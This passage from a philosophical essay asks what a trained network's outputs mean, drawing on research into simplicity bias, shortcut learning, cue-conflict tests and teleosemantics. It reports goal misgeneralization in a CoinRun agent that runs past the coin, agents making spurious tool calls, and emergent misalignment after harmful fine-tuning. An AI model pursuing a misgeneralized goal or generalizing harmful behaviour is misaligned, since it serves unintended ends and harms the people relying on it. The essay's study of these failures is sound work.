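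With the prejudiced assessors, total length clearly favors the wrong rule, the one that includes their prejudice. Writing the prejudice into the rule would take 20 bits, while correcting their 500 mistakes in 5,000 labels one at a time would take about 2,345 bits.

### Testing description length on networks

A theory of content that uses description length need not assume that networks minimise it. If they do, though, the calculations also predict what a network will learn, and so matter for the learned-behaviour reading. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested this prediction. In their theory, a network trained on N cases learns the rule that minimises

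(bits to describe the rule) + N × (average extra bits per label)

The extra bits are those the rule needs beyond what the best possible predictor needs. Describing the rule takes a fixed number of bits, but the number added by its errors grows with the amount of data, N, so more data should lead the network from simple rules to more accurate and complicated ones.

To test this, the researchers needed to measure the length of a rule that exists only as a network's weights. They used *prequential coding*. They trained a network on a small number of cases and calculated how many bits it needed to encode the labels of the next batch, then retrained it on all the cases so far and repeated the process. At first the network predicted badly and needed many bits per label, but this number later levelled off. The rule's estimated description length is the total number of bits above that final level,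 added up over all the labels. On this measure, a simple rule is one that the network can learn from few examples.

For the test, the researchers adapted a collection of handwritten digits. The network had to say whether each digit was smaller or greater than 5, and could use any of three cues:

| Cue | How hard to learn | How it relates to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the digit | easy | often goes with the label, but differently in different sources of pictures |
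| Shape of the digit | harder | determines the right answer |
| Watermark in the last column of pixels | hardest, because the network must memorise many random patterns | predicts the label well, but only for sources it has met in training |

The researchers estimated the description length of each cue separately, by shuffling the other cues so that only that one was useful. From these estimates they predicted how much training data it would take for a network to switch from relying mainly on one cue to relying mainly on another. They then trained new networks on training sets of different sizes. To find out which cue each network relied on, they shuffled one cue at a time among the test pictures and measured how far accuracy fell.

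In the trials with colour and shape, networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In the trials with shape and watermarks, networks relied on shape with intermediate amounts of data, but switched to the watermarks when they had enough data to make memorising them worthwhile. Networks switched to shape with less data when colour was less reliable, and they needed more data to switch from shape to watermarks when there were more watermark patterns. Across all the versions, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

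The theory wrongly predicts sudden changes, whereas real networks changed gradually and used both cues for a while. Marty and colleagues also considered only rules that each use a separate set of cues, and the rules in most real data are less neatly separated. Because they measured simplicity by how quickly a network learns each cue alone, the experiment doesn't connect learning to a standard of simplicity independent of networks. The theory's prediction is still substantial, since measuring each cue alone could have been a poor guide to what happens when the cues compete.

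On the learned-behaviour reading, these results mean that what an output is about could change from colour to shape to watermarks as the training set grows. More data does not always bring the content closer to what people wanted. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data could sometimes keep a network using the right cue.

### Small weights and short programs

Musat connects networks with Kolmogorov complexity more directly. Designers often use *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step of training, and networks trained in this way tend to do better on new cases. The *weight norm* measures the overall size of a network's weights, for example by adding up their absolute values. Musat proves that, for a certain kind of network, the smallest norm with which it can compute a function f is approximately

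K(f) / log₂ K(f)

if we count the smallest possible non-zero weight as 1. The ratio between the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. For a function whose shortest program is about a million bits long, the formula gives roughly 50,000.

The proof shows how to convert between networks and programs. To turn a network into a program, we list its non-zero weights and their positions. If there are m of them, each position takes about log₂ m bits, so a network with small weights gives a short program. To turn a program into a network, we store the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights and add a comparatively small circuit to read and run it. Each non-zero weight can then encode many bits through its position.

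The network must be able to apply the same layers repeatedly, with as much memory as it needs, so that it can run any program. It must also store its weights to a fixed precision. A network like SmartCredit, with ten layers that each run once, doesn't qualify. The theorem is about the best possible network, and Musat doesn't show that training will find it.

Even for a network that meets all these conditions, the theorem doesn't rank *high risk* and *high-then-low*. It describes the limit as K(f) grows, where a difference of 30 bits, or the length of an interpreter, is negligible. It gives some reason to expect weight decay to favour short programs, but it can't show which of two properties is simpler when they are close in complexity, and it doesn't remove the dependence on the choice of language.

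### The network's simplicity or the interpreter's

Machine learning offers a reason to prefer simplicity that doesn't assume the truth is simple. Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, argues that a learner who chooses from a limited class of rules can trust that a low error on the training cases probably means a low error on new ones. If the class is flexible enough to fit any labels, a good fit is no evidence of a low error on new cases. The number of adjustable quantities doesn't measure this flexibility. The rules "answer yes when sin(αx) is positive" have only one, α, yet for any number n, they can sort some set of n cases in every possible way.

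This supports Cappelen and Dever's demand that a low score be reliable. But it concerns whole classes of rules, and a class containing a single rule has no flexibility, so we can't use it to determine whether *late payment* is simpler than *renting*. To compare individual properties, we need a language or a learner, and the obvious candidates are the people who use the output and the network that produces it.

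Measures of simplicity can disagree. For a park ranger, "wolf" and "snow" are both short, familiar words, and "wolf" fits the 1,000 labels better. For a network that starts from pixels, "snow" may be thousands of bits shorter to describe. On the labels-only reading, the same labels could make the output mean "wolf" by the ranger's measure and "snow" by the network's.

The network's measure makes *high-then-low* less of a problem. If the applicants' files contain no dates, the network can't compute that property at all. If the files do contain dates, engineers can test the network on a file dated 2031. But this measure makes content depend on details that users never see. Marty and colleagues point out that a network already trained on other data has done part of the learning that some complicated rules require. Two banks could then train on the same labels, one starting from random weights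 and the other from a pretrained network, and end up with outputs that mean different things.

The interpreter's measure avoids this and fits better with the fact that people produced the labels using their own concepts. It is also closer in spirit to Cappelen and Dever's proposal to choose the theory of content that gives users the most knowledge. It does not imply that content is whatever the makers wanted. If Pat copies her labels from the column for renting, *renting* fits every label and is a simple property in her own language, so the output means "renting" even though she intended something else.

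But interpreters differ too, and some properties would be simple in a doctor's vocabulary but not in a patient's. The vocabulary of the people who supplied the labels may be the most defensible choice, since it is fixed when training happens and doesn't vary with each reader. A drawback is that this counts heavily against any property those people have no name for, even if the network has found one that fits the labels well.

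The network's measure of simplicity would still help predict when the output will be wrong. If "wolf" means wolf because that is simple for people, but snow is much simpler for the network, the ranger should expect the network to mislabel huskies in snow as wolves. Fixing the right meaning can take far fewer labels than teaching the network to apply it.

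## Do trained networks learn the simplest property that fits the labels?

Whether the ranger should expect these mistakes depends on which properties are easy for networks to learn, and on how much that ease determines what they learn. A held-out test can't show which property a network has learned if several fit the held-out labels equally well, so researchers use a *cue-conflict test*. They train a network on cases where several cues all predict the label, then test it on cases where the cues predict different labels.

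### Four cues that fit equally well

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test with pictures of squares, ellipses and triangles. The pictures varied in colour, shape, size and orientation, and each of these cues had three categories. In training, each label always came with the same category of every cue. For example, every picture labelled "1" might be a small red square, every "2" a medium-sized green triangle and every "3" a large blue ellipse. The test pictures included all the other combinations. If the network outputs "1" for a small blue triangle, it is following size. If it outputs "2", it is following shape, and if it outputs "3", it is following colour.

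The researchers measured each network's accuracy four times, treating a different cue as the right answer each time. A network that follows only colour scores 100 per cent for colour and 33.3 per cent for each other cue, because colour gives the same answer as each other cue in a third of the full set of combinations.

The experiment used three kinds of network, each trained ten times from different random weights. All three scored near 100 per cent for colour. The plain layered network and the vision transformer stayed at 33.3 per cent for the other cues. ResNet20, which scans a picture for local patterns, also picked up size, shape and orientation, in that order.

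Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, using ethnicity, gender and age as the cues. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of these cues explained how the networks got every picture right when the cues agreed, so the researchers suspect the networks used an additional, unlabelled cue.

In the shapes experiment, all four cues fit the labels perfectly. On the learned-behaviour reading, "1" means something like *red* in the first two networks. The labels-only reading also gives *red* if we measure simplicity by what networks learn most easily. If we measure it by human vocabulary, "red" and "square" are about equally simple, so there may be no answer to what "1" means. With the faces, the output stands for some unidentified property on the learned-behaviour reading. On the labels-only reading, it might stand for ethnicity, in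 which case many of the outputs would be false.

### Why easy cues win

Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn to label the pictures by that cue alone with less than 1 per cent training error. They used the number of parameters in that network as a rough substitute for the cue's Kolmogorov complexity.

| Cue | Adjustable quantities needed |
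|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This is the same order in which ResNet20 relied on the cues. Their explanation is that far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. They cite a theoretical limit on the probability that random weights produce a function f,

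P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about 1,000.

To test the explanation, the researchers first trained networks to follow a chosen cue, using pictures that covered every combination of cues and were labelled by the chosen one. They then changed the weights by random amounts and retrained the networks on the original pictures, where all the cues agreed. The colour networks went back to following colour even after large changes. The others increasingly switched to colour as the changes grew. Shape survived larger changes than size did, although size was the simpler cue, so the order in which cues survived doesn't exactly match their simplicity.

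Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested the idea on a problem small enough to analyse fully. The problem is like sorting loan files with seven yes-or-no entries into high and low risk. There are 128 possible files and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) ways to sort them. The researchers chose a target rule, trained networks on 64 of the files until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit any set of 64 labels, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than guessing on the other files.

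The networks did much better than that when the target rule was simple. To test whether a bias towards simplicity was responsible, the researchers weakened the bias by starting some networks with larger random weights. These networks made many more errors on simple targets. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. The results were similar for handwritten digits and photographs, though the researchers could not calculate the probabilities directly in those cases.

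A network can still learn a rule more complex than the simplest one that fits. There are roughly 2^K rules of complexity K, and a network with random weights produces any particular one with a probability of roughly 2^(−K). These two factors cancel, so the network is about equally likely to produce a rule at each level of complexity, even though any particular complex rule is much less likely than any particular simple one. Training on the same labels from 1,000 different sets of starting weights led to many different rules.

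The most common result was typically simpler than the target. On the labels-only reading, the output should still stand for the target, because more labels from the same source would rule out the simpler rule. The network would then get some new files wrong because it had learned too simple a rule. On the learned-behaviour reading, the output stands for the simpler rule, so the same answers are correct.

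### When the easy cue fits less well

In the cases so far, the competing cues fitted the training labels equally well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a cue's *predictivity*, how often it matches the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. They made artificial examples, each a list of 100 numbers containing two cues, and made a cue more available by scaling up its contribution to the list. One cue matched the label 90 per cent of the time and the other less often, but networks relied more on the second cue when it was available enough.

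The best strategy would use both cues, so the researchers counted only reliance on a cue beyond what that strategy required. This excess was larger in deeper networks and relatively small in networks whose units only multiply and add.

For a simplified network with one hidden layer, they derived a condition for relying more on cue 1 than on cue 2:

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Here a is a cue's availability and μ is a number that increases with its predictivity. μ is about 1.28 for a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time and about 0.52 for one that is right 70 per cent of the time. The network therefore relies more on the less predictive cue if that cue is more than about two and a half times as available. The condition depends on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

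In pictures, a feature's availability can depend on its area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and a standard image network relied on the larger shape's colour even when it was the worse predictor. On Waterbirds, a collection of images in which water birds usually appear against water, networks relied on the background more than its power to predict the label justified. They relied on it less when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or took out the background's colour.

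*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports more extreme cases. In one artificial task, a single straight boundary on the simplest cue could get at most 95 per cent of cases right. Other cues allowed perfect accuracy but needed boundaries with several pieces. The networks relied only on the simplest cue. So a trained network may learn a property too simple to fit all the labels, even when another property would fit them all. On the labels-only reading, the content then depends on how low a score must be, as it did with the wolves and the snow.

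Their best-known experiment used 50,000 pictures, each with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class always had a 0 above a car, and the other always had a 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. To find out which half a network used, the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures while leaving the vehicles in place, and then did the reverse. The networks did no better than chance when the digits were shuffled, but shuffling the vehicles made essentially no difference. Using larger networks, combining several networks, or training against deliberately misleading pictures did not stop the networks from relying on the digits.

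Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, got a small network to use the vehicles. Any grid of weights can be split into independent directions, ranked by how strongly each one affects the layer's output. In the first network, the two strongest directions in the first layer were digit detectors. Yunis recorded the three strongest directions in each layer, then started again with new weights and prevented training from using the recorded directions. Yunis added more directions to the forbidden list after each round of training.

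In the early rounds, swapping the 0s and 1s in the test pictures made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the cars and trucks changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 70 per cent of the pictures. The networks still made almost no errors in training, but they did worse on new pictures because the vehicles are harder to learn. The method failed on larger image networks. A related method, which rewards networks for representing pictures differently from one another, worked on those networks but did not improve on ordinary ensembles in language modelling.

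The labels stayed the same in every round as Yunis blocked more directions. The output's meaning therefore moved from the digit towards the vehicle only if that meaning depends on the network's learned behaviour.

Easy cues also tend to come first in training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a network on Waterbirds and tested the birds and the backgrounds separately every few passes through the data. Its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird. They proved, for a simplified network, that the misleading cue dominates at first if

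βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the misleading and the correct cue, and α is the share of training cases in which they agree. If they agree in 95 per cent of cases, the background needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. If they agree in 60 per cent, it must be five times as strong. While the condition's effect lasts, the network's expected answer is wrong for every water bird on land.

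### Labels without a pattern

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) shows that networks can represent complicated functions, even if they favour simple ones. The study replaced all the labels in a collection of photographs with random ones, so that a picture of a frog was as likely to be labelled "ship" as "frog". Standard networks learned to reproduce the random labels perfectly, with the same training settings as for the original labels. On new pictures they were wrong 90 per cent of the time, the same as guessing among ten categories.

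*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that networks' success on new cases can't be explained by their having only a limited set of simple functions to choose from. But this result is compatible with networks tending to learn a simple function when one fits the labels. No simple property fits random labels, so a network can reduce its error on them only by memorising the pictures.

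On the labels-only reading, the outputs of a network trained on random labels have no content, because no property would keep a low score as more random labels were added. On the learned-behaviour reading, "ship" stands for whatever strange property fits the network's outputs, and the outputs are mostly or entirely true. That seems a serious drawback of the learned-behaviour reading, since nobody would say that the network had discovered a category.

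Training on random labels can still teach a network something about pictures. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that this training could help a network learn a later task, although it did harm in some conditions. The labels contained no information about the pictures, so the network had learned from the pictures themselves. Yunis found that networks trained on true labels used fewer independent directions in their middle layers than networks trained on random labels, so memorising can affect a network's internal structure even when both networks fit their training labels.

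### Equally accurate networks

Two networks can do equally well on held-out cases and still rely on different properties. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the general problem *underspecification*, meaning that the training data and the test score don't determine which of many possible models training will produce.

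A held-out test can easily miss a difference between two models. Suppose one version of SmartCredit responds to late payments and another to renting, and they disagree about one applicant in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has about a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody they disagree about. If the bank later starts lending in a city where most people rent, the two versions could disagree about a large share of applicants.

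Which property a network learns can depend on its starting weights. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained the same kind of image network on pictures of cats and dogs in which a shortcut also predicted the label. A network that started from random weights relied on the shortcut. One already trained on ImageNet, which includes cats and dogs, relied more on the animals, which had become the easier cue for it.

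*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found that the order of training cases matters too. If a texture predicted the label very reliably early in training, networks often failed when texture and shape later indicated different labels. They did better if the texture was visible but less reliable at first. Blurring the pictures did not help if the texture still predicted the label. The benefit of early training with a less reliable texture could disappear quickly once the networks trained on new pictures in which the texture was reliable again.

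These differences in starting weights and order, like a change of update rule, affect what an output means only on the learned-behaviour reading. If a bank replaces one version of SmartCredit with another and wants to compare their errors, "high risk" must mean the same thing in both, so the labels-only reading seems better suited to this case.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Similar problems arise when a program learns to act. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an *agent* tries actions and receives a number, the *reward*, that measures how well it did. Training makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely. The reward serves a similar purpose to the labels and scoring rule in supervised training.

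In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. The character starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

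This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level. A third possibility was that the agent had learned to head for the wall beside the coin, but further experiments favoured "move right".

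An agent can collect coins without seeking them. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels. A program that only ran and jumped to the right, without looking at the screen, got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference could be due to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues' agents became much more likely to go for the coin when it was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find coins anywhere. But such variation isn't always so effective. Langosco's group also trained agents in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When the group moved the cheese around within a region near the corner, agents kept using location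 as a guide until the region was quite large.

Another maze experiment tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Either choice was consistent with the training reward, because the target in training had always been both yellow and a diagonal line.

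We can ask what target training gave an agent's moves, even though moves aren't statements. When the coin is always on the right, the coin and the right-hand end both fit every reward, so on the labels-only reading the target is whichever is simpler. If that is the right-hand end, running past the coin isn't a mistake, even though the programmers wrote the reward for the coin. When 2 per cent of coins are moved, only the coin fits every reward, so it can be the target on the labels-only reading. On the learned-behaviour reading, the target is the right-hand end in the first case and something much closer to the coin in the second.

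Average reward gives an agent little incentive to learn the difference between getting the coin and running right. If 2 per cent of levels have a moved coin, an agent that always runs right loses an average of at most 0.2 out of 10 points per level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. This made the wrong goal less common but did not eliminate it.

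### Tests on large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards. Large *pretrained* models first learn from a huge, general dataset, which could make the intended property easier to learn, as it did with the cats and dogs.

For image models, much of the debate concerns shape and texture. A test by Geirhos and colleagues uses pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually classify these pictures by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 classify by texture in 70 to 80 per cent of trials. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that networks trained with language as well as pictures shifted markedly towards shape.

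But it is hard to interpret the usual score, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives as

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. If a model gives 200 shape answers, 50 texture answers and 750 others, its shape bias is 80 per cent, although it followed the shape in only a fifth of the pictures. The same study found that some of the supposed textures contained outlines of the objects they came from. *Visual Anagrams* found that removing the texture from the background but not from the object raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training meant to teach them shape did.

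*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) weakened one cue at a time and measured how far accuracy fell. Unlike the forced-choice test, this method showed no bias towards texture in those networks. Models trained on pictures with language came closest to people. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that the two kinds of test can disagree because a forced-choice test shows which cue a network follows when the cues conflict, not how much it needs each cue for ordinary pictures. On the learned-behaviour reading, a forced-choice test alone may therefore not determine what an output is about.

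A bias towards simplicity can also help large models. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) studied CLIP, a family of models that learn from pictures and text. After further training on particular tasks, models with a stronger bias towards simplicity did better on pictures from new sources, while more complex models better resisted changes meant to mislead them.

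Models that handle both pictures and text can still follow superficial cues. *PragMatch* (2026) tested whether they could distinguish a sarcastic caption from one that is merely unrelated to its picture. The researchers removed cues that often go with sarcasm from the sarcastic captions and added them to the unrelated ones. A model had to get both members of a pair right to succeed. Six of the eight set-ups did worse than on unaltered pairs, and most scored well below 30 per cent. Two models called almost everything "not sarcastic", so changing the cues could hardly affect their answers.

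*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that equally strong correlations can have very different effects. It used reinforcement learning to train agents that could search the web or run Python code. When the researchers added a tag suggesting web search to some factual training questions, the agents later made many more unnecessary searches on mathematics problems with the same tag. The measure of extra searching rose by 39.2 on one test set. When the researchers added a tag suggesting code to mathematics questions in the same proportions, the measure of extra Python use on factual questions changed by less than 1 on one test set and at most 3.8 on another.

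Developers often give a finished language model further training, called *fine-tuning*, on a narrow task. If the examples are harmful, the model sometimes starts behaving badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. The examples fit both "behave badly on this task" and the shorter rule "behave badly". Yet *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the broad effect consistently in only two of twelve openly available models, both with more than 200 billion adjustable quantities. The models learned the narrow task first, and stopping training then usually avoided the broad effect while keeping more than 90 per cent of performance on the task.

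In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. The two results are compatible if the broad rule fits the examples slightly better after enough training. Zhang's group could also partly predict a model's behaviour on particular questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning. So which rule is simple for a large model may depend heavily on what the model has already learned, and a short description in English is a poor guide to which rule that is.

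### What a tester can do

A bank that wants to know what SmartCredit's "high risk" responds to can't find out from the training data if the rival properties always occurred together. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), says that making a model use the right cue is then impossible without further information. The tester has to supply that information, starting with a list of rival properties. For the loan table, the list might include late payment, renting, both together and either one.

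The tester then needs cases on which the rivals disagree. Two kinds of applicant are enough to separate these four:

| Property the output might track | Late payer who owns a home | Punctual payer who rents |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | high risk | low risk |
| Renting | low risk | high risk |
| Both together | low risk | low risk |
| Either one | high risk | high risk |

One applicant of each kind won't do, because a network may respond to several properties and make occasional errors. If the program outputs "low risk" for 100 randomly chosen punctual renters, the tester can be fairly confident that it would call fewer than 3 per cent of such people high-risk. (If the true figure were 3 per cent, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 100.)

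If there are few real applicants of the right kind, the tester can change just one entry in an existing file. Mucsányi and colleagues describe two versions of this test. In the first, the tester removes the late payments, and if this hardly affects the program's performance, the program must be relying on something else. In the second, the tester changes the housing entry, and the program relies on housing if its performance gets much worse. But edited files can be unrealistic. A file that shows a large mortgage and no home may get an odd result for reasons unrelated to renting.

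It also helps to test the program on data from another source. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) examined fake-news and sarcasm detectors that relied on text length. A held-out test couldn't reveal this, because length predicted the held-out labels too. The study recommends adding a test on a separate collection and another that controls for length.

These results are evidence of what "high risk" means on the learned-behaviour reading, while on the labels-only reading the labels have already settled the meaning and the results show which applicants the program is likely to misdescribe. Either way, the tester should report how many of the program's outputs the best property on the list accounts for. If late payment matches 85 per cent of them, something else determines the other 15 per cent, as with the unlabelled cue in the face experiment. The tester should also name the rival properties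 that no test case distinguished from the best one. For SmartCredit, these would include *high-then-low*, unless someone had tried a file dated after 2030, and any property nobody had thought to list.

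## Is content fixed by training history or by present use?

A tester who finds that SmartCredit responds to renting will probably say that the program isn't performing its function. Many philosophers of mind think that a thing's function also helps explain what it represents. On their view, called *teleosemantics*, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about.

Teleosemantic theories take their idea of function from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. Such a function is *etiological*, meaning it comes from a thing's causal history. A thing can have this kind of function without performing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland that is too damaged to secrete melatonin but still has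 the function of secreting it. Similarly, a state can have the function of carrying information about flies and sometimes fail to carry it, which is how teleosemantics allows for error.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is a form of artificial selection and that a trained model's weights encode the functions it was selected to perform. This makes teleosemantics a rival to anchoring, though both theories rely on training history. On Cappelen and Dever's anchoring account, content depends on which property fits the labels, whereas teleosemantics makes it depend on why training kept the weights it did.

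### How training could give an output a function

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from *indication*, the relation smoke has to fire. A state can't indicate a fire that isn't there, so he proposed that a representation is a state with the *function* of indicating something. A state can acquire this function through learning. Suppose a certain brain state usually occurs in an animal when there is a peanut on its left. When the animal reaches left and gets the peanut, the reward strengthens the link between the state and the movement. The link exists because the state indicated a peanut. Once the learning period is over, the state misrepresents if it occurs when there is no peanut.

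SmartCredit's training could count as its learning period. If one of its units is active for late payers, the update rule strengthens the unit's connection to "high risk", because that reduces the error. When a clerk's typing mistake later activates the unit, the unit misrepresents the applicant. So far, Dretske's theory agrees with anchoring, since on both, training creates a tie that survives later mistakes.

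Accounts of content can differ on what the wolf detector represents. By Dretske's definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition has probability 1 given the state and certain background conditions. The detector output "wolf" for 500 training photographs, all of which showed snow but only 480 of which showed a wolf. By this standard the output indicated snow and not wolves, so it could only acquire the function of indicating snow. Dretske could say that huskies in snow violate the background conditions, but he would need a reason other than wanting the answer to be "wolf".

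In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) adds that Dretske's theory requires a state to indicate something before learning puts it to use. In a network that starts with random weights, however, useful correlations mostly develop during training.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at a representation's *consumers*, the systems that use it. When a honeybee dances, other bees fly a certain distance in a certain direction. Such flights helped colonies survive when there was nectar at the end, so the dance represents nectar at that place.

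SmartCredit's consumers could be the bank's loan officers. Refusing an applicant saves the bank money only if she would have defaulted, so on Millikan's approach "high risk" may mean that she would default. It could mean this even if the assessors labelled every self-employed applicant "high risk", whereas anchoring could make their prejudice part of the content. But this kind of content requires a history of successful use, and the bank has little evidence of success because nobody can default on a loan that the bank refused. During training, the only consumer was the scoring procedure, for which an output succeeded whenever it matched the label.

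Shea's own theory covers more kinds of learning than Dretske's. He defines a *task function* as an outcome that the system produces *robustly*, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. The outcome must also have stabilised the behaviour that leads to it, or be something that people designed the system to produce. It can stabilise behaviour through natural selection, through learning from feedback or by helping an organism stay alive. An internal state represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system performs its task.

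One of Shea's examples is a toy robot that moves along a line. A register r tracks its position, and another register t sets where it will stop. The robot moves until t − r is zero. t changes at random until the robot happens to reach a charging point, say at position 10, and then stays fixed. Learning has now made reaching the charger a task function, and the robot succeeds because r correctly represents the robot's position. If a fault later makes r read 2 too high, the robot stops at 8 and misses the charger because r misrepresents its position.

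Training on labels is also learning from feedback, so one of SmartCredit's task functions could be to output "high risk" for people with that label. Another could be to detect people who are in fact high risk, since the designers built it to do that. Shea counts design functions as task functions but leaves them out of his main theory, because they depend on what designers think and he wants to explain where content comes from in the first place.

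A theory based on feedback solves some problems that the simplest-property formula leaves open. A network with random weights has no content, whatever labels we pair with it, because no feedback has shaped it. If a reversed update rule trains SmartCredit to output "high risk" for low-risk people, the content reverses too, as Cappelen and Dever thought it should. Some philosophers hold that recent selection determines function, so a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. By that standard, the duck detector comes to represent teal if it is retrained to detect them, even if the old mallard labels outnumber the new ones. It is still vague how recent the selection has to be.

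### Fly, food or small dark thing?

A frog shoots out its tongue when a certain cell in its eye fires. Flies usually make the cell fire, but a small dark pellet on a wire will too. The cell's firing might therefore represent a fly, food or a small dark thing. Likewise, training may have selected SmartCredit's output for its connection with defaulters, with people *labelled* as defaulters, or with a cue such as renting that predicts the label.

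In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez shows why past success alone can't decide between such candidates. He imagines a creature that grabs and eats anything orange and round. Most such things around it are peaches, which are good for it. He calculates how much the detector has contributed to how many offspring the creature has, and the answer is the same whether we call it a peach detector or a detector of orange round things.

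We can score the wolf detector in a similar way, adding one point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer. If we call it a detector of wolves, it scores 480 − 20 = 460 on the wolves and 460 on the huskies, a total of 920. If we call it a detector of snow, it scores 460 on the snowy photographs and 460 on the others, which gives the same total from the same successes and failures, grouped differently.

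Shea replies that selection is a causal process. Frogs survived because the things they caught were nutritious, not because those things were small and dark. Philosophers distinguish between selection *of* a thing and selection *for* a property. If a sieve lets through only small balls, and all the small balls happen to be green, it selects green balls, but for their size. Similarly, training selected a network that responds to renting, but only because renters tended to have the label "high risk". Renting is then like being small and dark in the frog's case, and the network's "high risk" doesn't mean renting.

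Some in this tradition would disagree. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, Karen Neander holds that a toad's perceptual state represents small, dark, moving things because the state's function is to respond reliably to them. On her approach, "high risk" might mean renting after all. This disagreement resembles the one between the labels-only and learned-behaviour readings.

Shea's causal test works less well at separating defaulters from people labelled as defaulters. If Pat mislabels a borrower who repaid, training rewards the network for matching her mistake, so training seems to select for matching the labels. One of Shea's own examples supports this conclusion. A child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, and Shea says the function of the clapping is to make the parent smile, so the function comes from the feedback itself.

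Coelho Mollo (2026), in *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, raises the same worry about networks generally. He doubts whether training is the kind of learning that can give states representational functions. Even if it is, he argues, we must show that training selected for facts about the world rather than for people's representations of those facts. Otherwise a network would represent only how certain people represent the world.

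A defender of teleosemantics can reply that the labels have a function too. Millikan lets a new thing derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. Suppose banks keep using supervised training because it produces programs that find defaulters. Finding defaulters is then a function of the training process, and SmartCredit can inherit it even though the scoring rule never checks for defaults. This seems the best reply, but it makes the function depend partly on what banks use training for. If Pat copies the labels from the renting column, it could also give the surprising answer that the output has inherited the function of detecting defaulters, although training shaped it only to detect renters.

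Shea accepts that some indeterminacy will remain. He thinks the frog's cell doesn't distinguish between flies and flying nutritious objects, and he doesn't expect such a simple system to. For Lucie, who pays on time, it may not matter whether "high risk" means a defaulter or someone the assessors would call a defaulter, if the assessors would have judged her correctly. But it matters a great deal to a self-employed applicant whom prejudiced assessors would have labelled "high risk".

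### Whether content is partly a matter of convenience

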